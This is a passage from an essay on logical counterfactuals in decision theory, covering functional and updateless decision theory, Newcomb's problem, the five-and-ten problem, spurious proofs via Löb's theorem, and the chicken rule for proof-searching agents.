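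A better suggestion is that the true conditional means only that some algorithm would decide halting if we gave it complete information about validity. Being given information is possible, so the conditional no longer has an impossible antecedent. Jenny concedes that this gives the right answers. He objects that Hartley Rogers's textbook, from which a generation of mathematicians learned the subject, explains the idea through counterfactuals before it introduces algorithms that receive such information. That objection is about how people learn the idea, so it shouldn't trouble anyone who wants a usable definition. The same method works for some counterfactuals about programs. If the predictor's program calls yours as a subroutine, we can find out what it would do by giving it a 2 where it expects your answer. No mathematics has to change, because the rest of her program is a function that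 accepts either value. The method fails when the predictor instead studies your code and proves a theorem about it, because there is then no such place to put the 2.

Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a thread on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, doubted that Jenny's false conditional means anything. To judge it, Chow tried to picture a possible world where an algorithm decides first-order logic, and to ask whether arithmetical truth is also decidable there. If there is no such world, he wrote, he no longer knows what the sentence means. He suspected a bait-and-switch, in which Jenny relies on our feeling that the supposition is possible and then tells us it isn't. Jenny (2016) replied that perhaps Chow was picturing an impossible world. Jenny added that he would be content if the standard account were right for a wider notion of possibility that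 includes such worlds.

This answers Chow about computability, because Jenny can describe each of his worlds exactly, but it doesn't carry over to the outputs of programs. In the summary that opened the thread, Jenny explains that his conditionals suppose the falsity of the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do whatever any algorithm can. He does not suppose that some Turing machine decides first-order logic. Burgess (2016), a logician replying in the same thread, at first thought the proposal concerned denials of mathematical truths, and saw the point only when he understood that it didn't. Jenny therefore leaves mathematics intact and supposes false only a thesis that links it to an informal notion. There is no such thesis to suppose false in the case of "this program returns 2", because that sentence is itself a statement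 of arithmetic, which Q refutes.

### Giving the words other meanings

"If Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets" can naturally be read as supposing that people use "planet" more broadly, while nothing in the sky changes. Kocurek and the philosopher Ethan Jerzak treat impossible suppositions in the same way. As Kocurek describes it, one evaluates a counterpossible by taking pairs of a possible world and an interpretation of the words, picking the reasonable pairs that make the if-part true, and checking whether they also make the then-part true. For a language with only "not", "and", "or" and "if ... would", this approach yields the same logic as impossible worlds, but the two differ in richer languages.

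The approach also offers an answer to Schwarz's doubt about probability. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that an agent who supposes that a function returns a different value will presumably stay certain of the Peano axioms, since an agent unsure whether 0 = 1 can't calculate anything. But those axioms entail that the function does not return that value. The agent is then certain of the axioms but not of something they entail, which violates the laws of probability. The incoherence matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT can use an adapted version of a theorem by James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preference. Joyce's theorem assumes that supposing something leaves the probabilities coherent.

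Kocurek considers an agent that supposes an outright contradiction, "A and not A". If this has probability 1, then A and "not A" each have probability 1, although the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. He answers that this mixes up two languages. The laws of probability apply to "and" and "not" as the theorist means them, but the supposition is in the agent's language, and under the supposition the agent's "not" may mean something else. So the agent's sentence "A and not A" can have probability 1 while the theorist's contradiction, formed from the same A, has probability 0. A more familiar example is an agent who reasons in intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" in general. The agent may be unsure of that sentence, but the theorist can still describe the agent's beliefs with ordinary probabilities.

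This resolves the formal worry. The agent can keep accepting the sentences we call the Peano axioms, because they no longer rule out the supposed output once "plus" or "implies" is reinterpreted. An expected-utility calculation also needs mutually exclusive states, such as "full" and "empty", which the theorist's language provides.

But it doesn't say which interpretation to use, and an objection that Jenny raises against a similar idea applies here. If the phrase "algorithmically decidable" covered the validity problem, the smallest change to its meaning would add only that problem, which doesn't explain why the halting problem would be decidable too. Presumably it would be because a solution to one would give a solution to the other, but then that fact is the explanation and the change of meaning adds nothing. Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty. We can let the name of your program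 stand for a function that returns "two boxes" and leave every box in the world as it was. To get FDT's answer, we must choose a pair in which the predictor also did something different, and we need a reason for choosing it. Kocurek accepts that what counts as a reasonable interpretation depends on the context, and that this part of the problem remains.

### Surgery on a graph

In their 2015 paper on counterpossibles, Soares and Fallenstein try two methods, one of which uses graphs. Several philosophers have likewise added nodes for necessary facts to Pearl's causal models. An arrow from one node to another means that the first node's value helps determine the second's, by a stated rule. To suppose that a node has a different value, we intervene on it, as Pearl does on a cause, and recompute the nodes downstream.

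If a node for the sum 6288 + 1048 has arrows to the displays of the calculators in Paris and Tokyo, setting the node to 7337 changes both displays to 7337. The sum 6288 + 1049 keeps its correct value, which is also 7337, unless it has an incoming arrow with the rule "add one to the first sum", in which case it becomes 7338. No contradiction spreads, because the procedure only follows arrows and does not derive what else the new value implies. The result is also an ordinary probability distribution over the nodes' values. Schwarz's worry arises only if someone adds the axioms of arithmetic to the graph and tries to derive all their consequences.

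What the supposition holds fixed depends on where the arrows go, and logic doesn't determine that. If adding one to the first sum yields the second, then subtracting one from the second yields the first, so an arrow in either direction would represent the same mathematical fact. No experiment can settle which arrow is right. The subroutine test provides a partial rule by drawing an arrow from a function to any program that calls it.

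Levinstein and Soares leave such questions to later work because, they say, FDT's verdicts are clear in the cases they discuss. But it is easy to find other cases where FDT's verdict is unclear.

### Betting on Logic

The Betting on Logic problem uses the payoffs from a problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed about betting on the past. You must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that PA proves that your algorithm returns "Bet 2".

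| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

Whether P is true or false, Bet 1 leaves you $9 better off than Bet 2. But two of the four combinations of bet and truth value cannot occur. Your algorithm halts, so PA proves that it returns whatever it does return, and because PA is consistent, it does not prove otherwise. If you take Bet 2, P is true and you win $1, whereas if you take Bet 1, P is false and you lose $1.

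If we draw the graph so that PA's theorems are not downstream of your algorithm, P keeps its probability p whichever output you suppose. Bet 1 is then worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars, so FDT takes Bet 1 and loses a dollar. If we instead draw an arrow from your algorithm's output to P, supposing "Bet 1" makes P false and gives −$1, while supposing "Bet 2" makes P true and gives +$1, so FDT takes Bet 2. The definition of FDT doesn't specify which graph to use.

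One argument for putting the theorems upstream is that FDT copies the structure of CDT, which treats the past and the laws of nature as outside the agent's control. The axioms of arithmetic seem at least as far outside it. However, P is about a theorem, and no axiom of PA is about your program. What PA proves about the program depends on what the program does. The reply is that the axioms and the rules of proof together determine every theorem, so if they stay fixed, P does too.

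Both sides have a point, because a counterfactual about your program's output can hold fixed what the reference theory proves or that it is reliable, but not both. Suppose the reference theory is PA, your program in fact returns "Bet 1", and you imagine that it returned "Bet 2". If PA's theorems stay the same, PA proves a falsehood about your program in the imagined case, and keeping PA right about programs would require changing its theorems.

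There is a fairly good reason to prefer reliability. A line-by-line record of your program's run can be turned into a proof in PA of what the program returns, so someone who searches PA's proofs until one settles your output is a perfect predictor. According to FDT, a predictor who runs your program would have found something different if the program had returned something different. It would be odd to deny this of a predictor who writes the run down as a proof.

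The wording of the bet matters as well. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, in which Schwarz discusses Ahmed's cases, describes a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. You can't lose this bet. But if you had bet against the proposition, at least one thing would have been different from how it actually is, so you would have won that bet too, and at better odds. The sentence "everything is just as it actually is" is trivially true by itself, but not when it is embedded in a counterfactual. "Your algorithm" in Betting on Logic is ambiguous too. If it means whichever algorithm you happen to have (the *de dicto* reading), Bet 2 is the obvious choice, because P would be true if you had a program that returned "Bet 2". The problem tests logical counterfactuals only if P contains the code of your actual program. The bookmaker must also settle the bet by looking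 for the proof. If he instead infers whether P is true from which bet you take, your winnings depend on your act, and even a causal theorist will take Bet 2.

### Bets on the laws of nature

Ahmed aimed his cases at CDT, and Levinstein and Soares use one of them against it. In Schwarz's version, you have strong evidence that a deterministic system S is the true system of natural laws. Let DL be the hypothesis that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with S, entails that you will lower your hand. In Past, you badly want DL to be true, and you would also enjoy raising your hand. You can't influence the state of the world 10,000 years ago, so according to CDT you should raise it. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that you should lower it. Schwarz leans towards raising it, because DL seems to him like a prediction in Newcomb's problem, which you would like to be in your favour but can't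 affect.

Betting on Logic has the same structure as Past, with PA's theorem in place of DL. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem may therefore be comfortable taking Bet 1. This is a problem for advocates of FDT, because FDT is meant to improve on CDT but would lead to the same choice they criticise CDT for.

The other problem, Laws, troubles Schwarz more. Raising your hand now counts as affirming S and lowering it as denying S, and you want to speak the truth. If DL is true, raising your hand would mean that S is false, so you would affirm a falsehood. Lowering it would leave a small chance that S is false and your denial is correct. If DL is false, lowering your hand would mean that S is false, so your denial would certainly be correct, while raising it would leave some risk of error. Lowering is better in both cases, so CDT recommends denying a theory for which you have strong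 evidence.

Schwarz discusses three responses. The first, from Cian Dorr, is that if you had acted differently, the distant past would have been different and the laws the same. This gives Ahmed's answer in both problems, but Schwarz objects that the happy past would not be a result of your lowering your hand, so it is hard to see why it should count in favour of doing so. The second response appeals to impossible worlds in which you act differently but the past and the laws stay the same. Schwarz once proposed this himself, and Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren develop it. The third is that CDT has no verdict here. Schwarz now prefers this response because the operation of supposing may be undefined for such propositions, and he is tempted to conclude that there is no fact about what you should do.

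Dorr's proposal resembles the graph with an arrow from your output to PA's theorem, since both hold a general principle fixed and let a particular fact vary. But Dorr's alternative past is possible, while PA could not have proved something else about the same program.

An arithmetic version of Laws strengthens the case for that arrow. Let returning 1 count as affirming that PA proves only truths about what programs return, and returning 2 as denying it. You win a prize for being right, plus a cent for returning 2. Hold PA's theorems fixed, and suppose PA proves that you return 1. Then returning 1 would be right, but so would returning 2, because PA would have proved a falsehood about you. If PA instead proves that you return 2, both answers would be wrong by the same reasoning. In either case the prize doesn't depend on your answer, so you return 2 for the extra cent and lose the prize, since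 PA is in fact reliable. With an arrow from your output to the theorem, what PA proves about you is true whatever you return, so you return 1 and win the prize.

But the arrow doesn't fully specify the counterfactual. Suppose you actually return 1, and in the imagined case you return 2 and PA proves that you return 2. PA's axioms haven't changed, so they still imply that you return 1. Either PA has become inconsistent in the imagined case, or it no longer proves something that follows from its axioms. The difference would affect the payoff of a side bet on PA's consistency, but the graph doesn't determine which is the case without another arrow.

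## Reading counterfactuals off proofs, and how misleading proofs arise

A graph of logical dependence needs someone to draw its arrows. Another approach lets proofs find the dependence. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes the world as a program U() that takes no input and returns a number, the agent's payoff. The agent is a program A() that U() calls wherever the agent's choice matters, and A() has access to the code of both. Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

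```
U():
  opaque = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, else 0
  if A() = 1: return opaque
  else: return opaque + 1,000
```

On this approach, "if the agent did a, it would get u" means the reference theory proves A()=a → U()=u. The agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length, notes every implication of this form, and returns the action with the highest u. Here PA has short proofs that A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and that A()=2 → U()=1,000. Both follow from the code of U(), regardless of the code of A(), so the agent takes one box.

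The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) describes a predictor that runs a differently written program that always gives the same output as A(). Evaluating two-boxing by replacing each call to A() with a 2 would make the agent take both boxes but leave the prediction unchanged. A proof about U() can use the fact that the two programs agree, so its conclusion covers the prediction too.

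The implications are material conditionals, and all but one have a false antecedent. Slepnev explains why the agent can use them anyway. The implication about the action the agent returns has a true antecedent, so if the theory is sound, the agent gets the payoff it expected. The other implications will also look consistent to the agent. If the theory proved two different payoffs for one action, it would prove that the agent doesn't take that action, and so prove that the action yields any payoff, however large. An agent that found such a proof would take the action, and the theory would have proved a falsehood.

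A commenter under Slepnev's post noticed a gap in this argument. Suppose the agent proves that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 1,000. It takes action 2 and does get 1,000, but the argument doesn't show that action 1 would have yielded 5.

### How a program refers to itself

To prove anything about A() in PA, we must first express "A() = 1" in the language of arithmetic. This sentence means that some number encodes a complete run of A() ending in 1. A run is a list of memory states, each coded as a number. *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?* describes a way to pack a list into two numbers x and y. The first item is the remainder when you divide x by 1 + y, the second is the remainder when you divide x by 1 + 2y, and so on. For example, x = 12 and y = 4 encode the list 2, 3, because 12 leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 9.

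A() also has to search for proofs about its own code, but no program can contain a full quotation of its own text, because the program would have to be longer than itself. Programmers get round this by quining. They write the program with a blank in it, then put a quotation of that incomplete text in the blank. The program includes an instruction to fill the blank in the quoted text with the same quotation, which produces the text of the whole program.

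The diagonal lemma does the same for formulas. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, writes a rule for an agent with an arbitrary description x, such as "cooperate if PA proves that the agent described by x does better by cooperating". The lemma then gives a formula equivalent to the rule applied to that formula's own code number. This method also covers agents that no computer could run, because the rule can depend on whether a proof of any length exists.

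### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and U() returns the value of the bill it takes. Demski and Garrabrant give it a simple program. A() spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

(A()=5 → U()=x) ∧ (A()=10 → U()=y),

where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. You would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. But if the search is long enough, it takes the $5.

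Let S be the sentence (A()=5 → U()=5) ∧ (A()=10 → U()=0), and suppose that PA proves S. The agent's search succeeds, since S has x greater than y, and the agent returns 5. The first half of S is then true because U() returns 5, and the second half is true because A()=10 is false and a false statement implies everything. So if PA proves S, then S is true. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out and prove □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, so the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

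Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because PA proves that taking it yields nothing, and PA proves this only because the agent rejects the $10. Every step is valid, so further thought would not reveal a mistake.

If the agent examines only proofs of at most k symbols, S might be provable but have no proof short enough for the agent to find. The argument then needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which in turn needs the proof system to be reasonably efficient at checking its own proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies such a version to a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays against itself, the same circular reasoning makes its cooperation provable within k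 symbols for every large enough k, so both copies cooperate. Self-fulfilling proofs are therefore not always harmful, because what they make true depends on what the agent does when it finds one.

Replacing PA with a stronger theory would not help either. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains that Löb's theorem needs only self-referential sentences and three conditions on provability. First, if the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Second, if it proves an implication and its antecedent, it also proves the consequent. Third, the theory can itself prove the first condition in general form. Every extension of PA whose axioms an algorithm can recognise meets these conditions, so an agent that searches for proofs in such an extension still takes the $5.

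### What the agent must know about its search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheat slightly in their example, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for a payoff for each bill and take the better one. Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that the argument then requires PA to prove something about the agent's search order. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA proves both "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10". To conclude that the agent really takes the $5, PA has to prove that the agent will find the $0 version first. If the argument worked without this step, the same reasoning would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

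Benson-Tilsen works out what happens when the order is known. The agent has a provability oracle, an idealised device that determines whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent searches a list of possible payoffs and keeps the first one that PA proves to follow from the action. If PA does not refute the action, this is the true payoff. If PA refutes the action, every payoff follows from it, so the agent keeps the first one on the list. Its choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry of each list.

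In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the possible payoffs are $0, $5 and $10, and the agent breaks ties by taking the $10. Any of the three payoffs can come first on each bill's list, which gives nine combinations. Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 in two of them, when the list for the $10 bill begins with $0 and the list for the $5 bill begins with $5 or $10. If both lists begin with $0, the agent takes the $10 for a bad reason, because PA proves that it won't take the $5 and it therefore records that bill as worthless. A designer who doesn't know the true payoffs can guarantee the best choice only by putting the highest possible payoff first on every list. This has much the same effect as the chicken rule, which tells an agent to immediately take any action that PA proves it won't take.

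An agent that gets its proofs from elsewhere can also be misled. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the agent receives a proof from a helper program, checks that it is valid, and takes the action it shows to be best. The helper enumerates all proofs until it finds one of the statement that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5, although action 2 would in fact yield 10. If the search succeeds, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and the search does succeed. Checking the proof doesn't protect the agent, because the proof is valid.

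### Every untaken action implies everything

Löb's theorem explains how an agent can be misled while it is still deciding. A simpler problem arises when someone asks afterwards what another action would have led to. Suppose A() halts without consulting an oracle and returns a, and let b be a different action. Then any theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic proves A()=b → U()=u for every number u.

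This is because Q proves the correct output of any program that halts. T contains Q, so T refutes A()=b and therefore proves every implication with A()=b as its antecedent.

The result is the same whether T is Q, PA, a much stronger theory or true arithmetic. So if counterfactuals are implications that the reference theory proves, no choice of axioms can fix them for such an agent.

An agent that searches only proofs up to a fixed length can still get useful answers. The obvious refutation of A()=b describes the whole run, including every proof the agent examined, so it is too long for the agent to find. But proof length does not prevent misleading proofs about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, looks for an action that PA proves leads to it. The procedure recommends the first such action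 it finds. They apply it to a program that can choose High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and that always chooses Low. PA proves that the program does not choose Med, so it also proves that if the program chooses Med, it gets 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

People often reply that no real agent is certain of what it will do, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent 95% sure of being in a five-and-ten problem can go wrong in the usual way within that 95%. The uncertainty may also mislead the agent. Suppose a robot always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The robot then expects disaster if it goes right, because it would be malfunctioning, and that expectation may be its only reason for going left.

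### Preferring the right proofs

A natural fix is to trust the shortest proof. This works in the plain five-and-ten problem, because one can read the true payoffs directly from U(). But it can fail if U() does a long computation before it pays out the $10. Slepnev points out in the post on self-fulfilling proofs that the genuine proof then has to cover the computation, while a spurious proof can omit that part of the program and stay about as short as before.

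Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) describes an agent designed to avoid spurious proofs. The agent finds a proof of some payoff for each action and notes the length L of the longest. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that it does not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. Suppose it had found a spurious proof that the $10 bill yields nothing. In a simple world, the genuine proof that the bill yields $10 is also shorter than 10^L, and the two together give a short proof that the agent does not take the bill. The agent would then take the bill, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, the agent never finds the spurious proof. This works unless the genuine proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one. The guarantee also depends on how U() is written, so replacing U() with an equivalent program may break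 it.

Another idea is to accept only proofs that don't examine the code of A(). The proofs in Newcomb's problem meet this standard when U() calls A() by name. However, if the predictor runs a differently written program, the agent has to examine its own code to prove that the two programs agree. The restriction would exclude that proof, and the ability to prove such agreement is the main advantage of using proofs. *Decision Theories*, an online series on programs that play games against one another, considers the milder rule that an agent may never deduce its own output, but rejects it because the agent could deduce an equivalent statement without recognising it, and no program can recognise all such statements.

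The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a more modest principle, an informal conjecture that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ", then ψ is what would have happened if φ had been true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A()=1 → U()=10, and action 2 otherwise. PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would have yielded 10.

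PA nevertheless proves that action 1 yields 0. Add to PA the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Since it doesn't get 0, PA must be consistent. Since it takes action 1, its search must have succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, because PA can verify a successful search. If PA also proved that action 1 yields 0, it would be inconsistent, so it doesn't prove this. PA together with the added assumption is therefore consistent. The enlarged theory thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and PA refutes the assumption.

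PA does not prove that action 1 yields 10, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. If the agent's search has a length limit n, PA does prove that action 1 yields 10, but only by a proof longer than n, while the length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only logarithmically in n. The conjecture therefore gives the wrong answer. The error is the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its search must have succeeded", which reasons backwards from the action to its cause, a link that surgery on a graph would have cut.

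*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries adding the consistency of PA to the premises, even though this makes them contradictory when they include the assumption that the agent takes action 1. It then compares how long it takes to prove a claim from these premises with how long it takes to refute it. The shortest proof that the agent gets 10 now comes from reading the code of U(), so the method gives the right answer in the example. The comparison also fits the way mathematicians reason more confidently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false than if 1 = 2, because when a contradiction is quick to prove, so is everything else. But an update to the post reports a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later used proof lengths in a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical claims, which gives definite answers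 about impossible worlds.

All these criteria depend on details that the choice of a theory leaves open. When a commenter on Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) suggested preferring the most economical proof, Slepnev replied that one can defeat such a rule by adjusting the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others. Shortening a proof is just as easy. For any halting agent that takes the $5, PA proves that if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing. Suppose the proof is long, and add this implication to PA as an axiom. The new system has the same theorems, but the implication now has a one-line proof. A rule that prefers short proofs can therefore give two different answers for the same theory, depending on which list of axioms is used.

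## Making every action possible according to the theory

An untaken action implies every payoff only because the theory refutes the statement that the agent takes it. So instead of telling good proofs from bad ones, one can try to build an agent whose theory never refutes any of its actions. Slepnev and Nesov found such an agent in 2011, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes it. The agent has a provability oracle for a theory S, which could be PA, and follows three steps:

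1. Check each action a in turn. If S proves A()≠a, take a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a number u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u. If some action has no such number, stop without choosing anything.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which makes the agent take the first action a it checks for which S proves A()≠a. S would then have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, it doesn't prove A()≠a for any of the agent's actions, and the agent never has to use the rule.

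*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) compares the rule to the usual proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Given such a predictor, one could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The agent would likewise do the opposite of anything its own theory predicted about it. This doesn't lead to false predictions, because the theory makes no predictions about the agent.

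### Newcomb's problem with an oracle

Let U() be the program for Newcomb's problem, in which action 1 is taking one box and action 2 is taking both. The proof that the agent gets the million uses two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000.

As before, both implications follow from the code of U() alone.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

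Suppose S also proved A()=1 → U()=42. By Lemma 1, A()=1 would then imply that U() returns both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove A()≠1. The chicken rule would make the agent take action 1, so S would be unsound. The same argument works for action 2.

The agent therefore gets past step 1, finds 1,000,000 and 1,000 in step 2, and takes one box, so U() returns 1,000,000. The agent also chooses correctly in the five-and-ten problem for the same reason. A proof that taking the $10 bill yields nothing, combined with the genuine proof that it yields $10, would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The lengths of the proofs and the order in which the agent finds them don't matter.

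Slepnev originally wrote that a spurious proof would make S inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. The correction shows how much we have to assume about S. Suppose the agent checks action a first. If S proves A()≠a, it also proves that this proof exists, and hence that the agent takes a, so S is inconsistent. Now suppose S refutes b, which the agent checks second. To prove that the agent takes b, S would have to prove that the agent got past a, and so that S doesn't refute a. S cannot prove this about itself, but S with Con(S) added can, so S with Con(S) is inconsistent. For a two-action agent that uses PA, assuming that PA+1 is consistent is therefore enough to ensure that PA refutes neither action. Some consistent but unsound theories S become inconsistent when Con(S) is added.

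Under a milder rule, the agent would ignore any action that S refutes and take the best of the others. A reader of the post suggested this, and Nesov replied that the agent would then do whatever S proved it would do, for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Suppose the agent follows this rule in the five-and-ten problem, and takes the $5 if S refutes both actions. If S proves that the agent takes the $5, then S refutes taking the $10, so the agent ignores the $10 and takes the $5. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does.

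### Why the agent needs an oracle

No ordinary program that halts can follow the three steps. If one did and returned a, S would prove that it returns a and therefore that it doesn't return any other action. But then step 1 would have made the program return one of those other actions. The oracle removes this contradiction because the agent's output now depends on S not proving certain sentences, and S can't in general prove that it doesn't prove something.

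A reader suspected that this was circular, because a halting oracle handles ordinary programs, and A() is not one. Slepnev replied that the agent uses the oracle to check whether a program that lists the proofs of S ever reaches a certain sentence, not whether A() halts. That program is ordinary, even though the sentence may be about A().

Nobody can build such an oracle. In the slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev accepts this because the aim is to say which decision is correct, "never mind the reasoning cost". That seems reasonable for a definition, but no machine can follow it, so most of the work of building a machine remains.

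Nesov also gives a version without an oracle. Suppose the genuine proofs of what each action yields are at most L steps long. The agent first searches all proofs up to slightly more than 2L steps, and if one of them refutes an action, it takes that action. If there were a spurious proof of at most L steps, combining it with a genuine one would refute an action in a proof short enough for the agent to find. The agent would then take the action that S had refuted, which is impossible if S is sound, so there is no such spurious proof.

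However, the designer has to know L. A commenter pointed out that lengthening the search changes the agent's code, which could make the genuine proofs longer. Nesov agreed that L must still be an upper bound on their length after the change. This holds in Newcomb's problem, where the genuine proofs don't use the agent's code.

### What "optimal" now means

If S doesn't refute A()=a, then adding A()=a to S gives a consistent theory of the consequences of action a. In Newcomb's problem, the theory for taking both boxes implies that the agent gets $1,000, without also implying that the agent gets nothing or a billion dollars. This theory is unsound because the agent in fact takes one box. The worlds it describes can also be strange in other ways.

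We can now call an action optimal relative to S if S proves a payoff for every action and this action's payoff is the highest. Whenever such an action exists, the agent takes it. The earlier agents that searched for proofs up to a fixed length had no comparable standard, because which action they counted as best depended on the length limit in their code, and nothing in U() determined that limit.

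The words "relative to S" are essential. S can't prove Lemma 2, because the proof assumes that S is sound. If S is PA, the usual axioms of set theory can prove both Lemma 2 and that the agent takes one box. But set theory therefore refutes A()=2, and so proves, for every sum of money, that taking both boxes would have yielded that sum. Someone who wants to know what the agent would have got by acting differently must therefore reason in S, even if she accepts a much stronger theory.

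The agent needs to be unable to predict its action but able to predict the action's consequences. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, S must not prove "I cooperate", but it may prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates". Nesov suggests that controlling an event could mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given what you do.

Nesov at first thought the chicken rule had solved an old problem, because it seemed to turn any theory true of the actual world into a set of coherent counterfactual worlds. In a later comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov was much less enthusiastic, observing that one could get the same result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't analyse.

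For example, suppose an agent always returns 1, so S refutes A()=2. We can replace it with a program that queries the oracle on whether S proves 0 = 1, then returns 2 if so and 1 otherwise. The new program also returns 1, and a theory stronger than S can prove this. But S can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that the new program returns 2. However, we also have to make the same replacement in the predictor. If the predictor still runs the old program, S proves that the box is full whatever the new program returns, and that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. So we must already know every place where the world depends on the agent's program, even though the proofs were supposed to find those places for us.

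This is a serious objection for an observer who wants to analyse someone else's agent. It matters less to a designer who can write the chicken rule into the agent from the start, since the copies can then be identified as usual, by proving in S that they agree with A(). Nesov accepts that an agent might make itself opaque to S in this way, but doubts that anyone could make it opaque from outside.

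### Formulas in place of programs

Nisan replaces the program and its oracle with a formula of arithmetic, which the diagonal lemma supplies. The agent chooses between C and D by the following rule:

- If PA proves that the agent chooses C, choose D.
- Otherwise, if PA proves that it chooses D, choose C.
- Otherwise, if PA proves that C yields some a and D yields some b, with a greater than b, choose C.
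- Otherwise, choose D.

The first two lines are the chicken rule for an agent with two actions. If PA+1 is consistent, the agent never uses these lines, and when each action has a fixed payoff, it chooses C exactly when C's payoff is higher.

Nisan then lets the agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. Here C means cooperating and D means defecting. Both players get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. PA proves that the two copies choose alike, by considering three cases:

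- If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so both copies use the first line and defect.
- If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, then PA proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that each copy defects. Both use the second line and cooperate.
- If PA+1 is consistent, a copy cooperates only if PA proves that cooperating pays it more. Cooperating yields 1 or −1 and defecting yields 0 or 2, so the payoffs must be 1 and 0. PA has then proved that the copies choose alike, which gives the other copy the same reason to cooperate.

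Since the copies choose alike in all three cases, PA can prove that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0 without proving which case holds. Both copies therefore cooperate if PA+1 is consistent. The rule treats the two letters differently because D is the default, so Nisan also checked what happens if C means defecting and D means cooperating, and found that the copies still cooperate.

Nisan at first described the agent as computable but withdrew this when a reader questioned it. PA would prove what a computable agent chooses, but it can't prove what this agent chooses, even though the choice is definable in arithmetic.

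In Slepnev's slides the chicken rule appears without anyone having written it down. Let A be the sentence "the agent says yes" and U the sentence "the agent gets chocolate". The agent says yes exactly when PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate:

A ↔ □(A → U)

If the chocolate is the reward for saying yes, then U ↔ A, so PA proves A → U and the agent says yes. If the chocolate is the reward for saying no, then U ↔ ¬A, so A → U is equivalent to ¬A and the agent's rule becomes A ↔ □¬A. The agent then says yes exactly when PA proves that it says no. If PA is consistent, there is no such proof, so the agent says no and gets the chocolate.

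Slepnev's agent for Newcomb's problem goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and checks whether some action provably leads to each one. The best outcome is getting both sums, $1,001,000 in all. No action really leads to it, so PA could prove that an action does only by proving that the agent doesn't take that action. The agent would then take it, as the chicken rule requires.

### Searching from the best payoff down

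Starting with the best outcome also matters for Benson-Tilsen's agents, which have no chicken rule. For each action, these agents go through a known list of payoffs and record the first one that PA proves the action leads to. The payoff depends only on the action, and PA proves the true payoff of every action.

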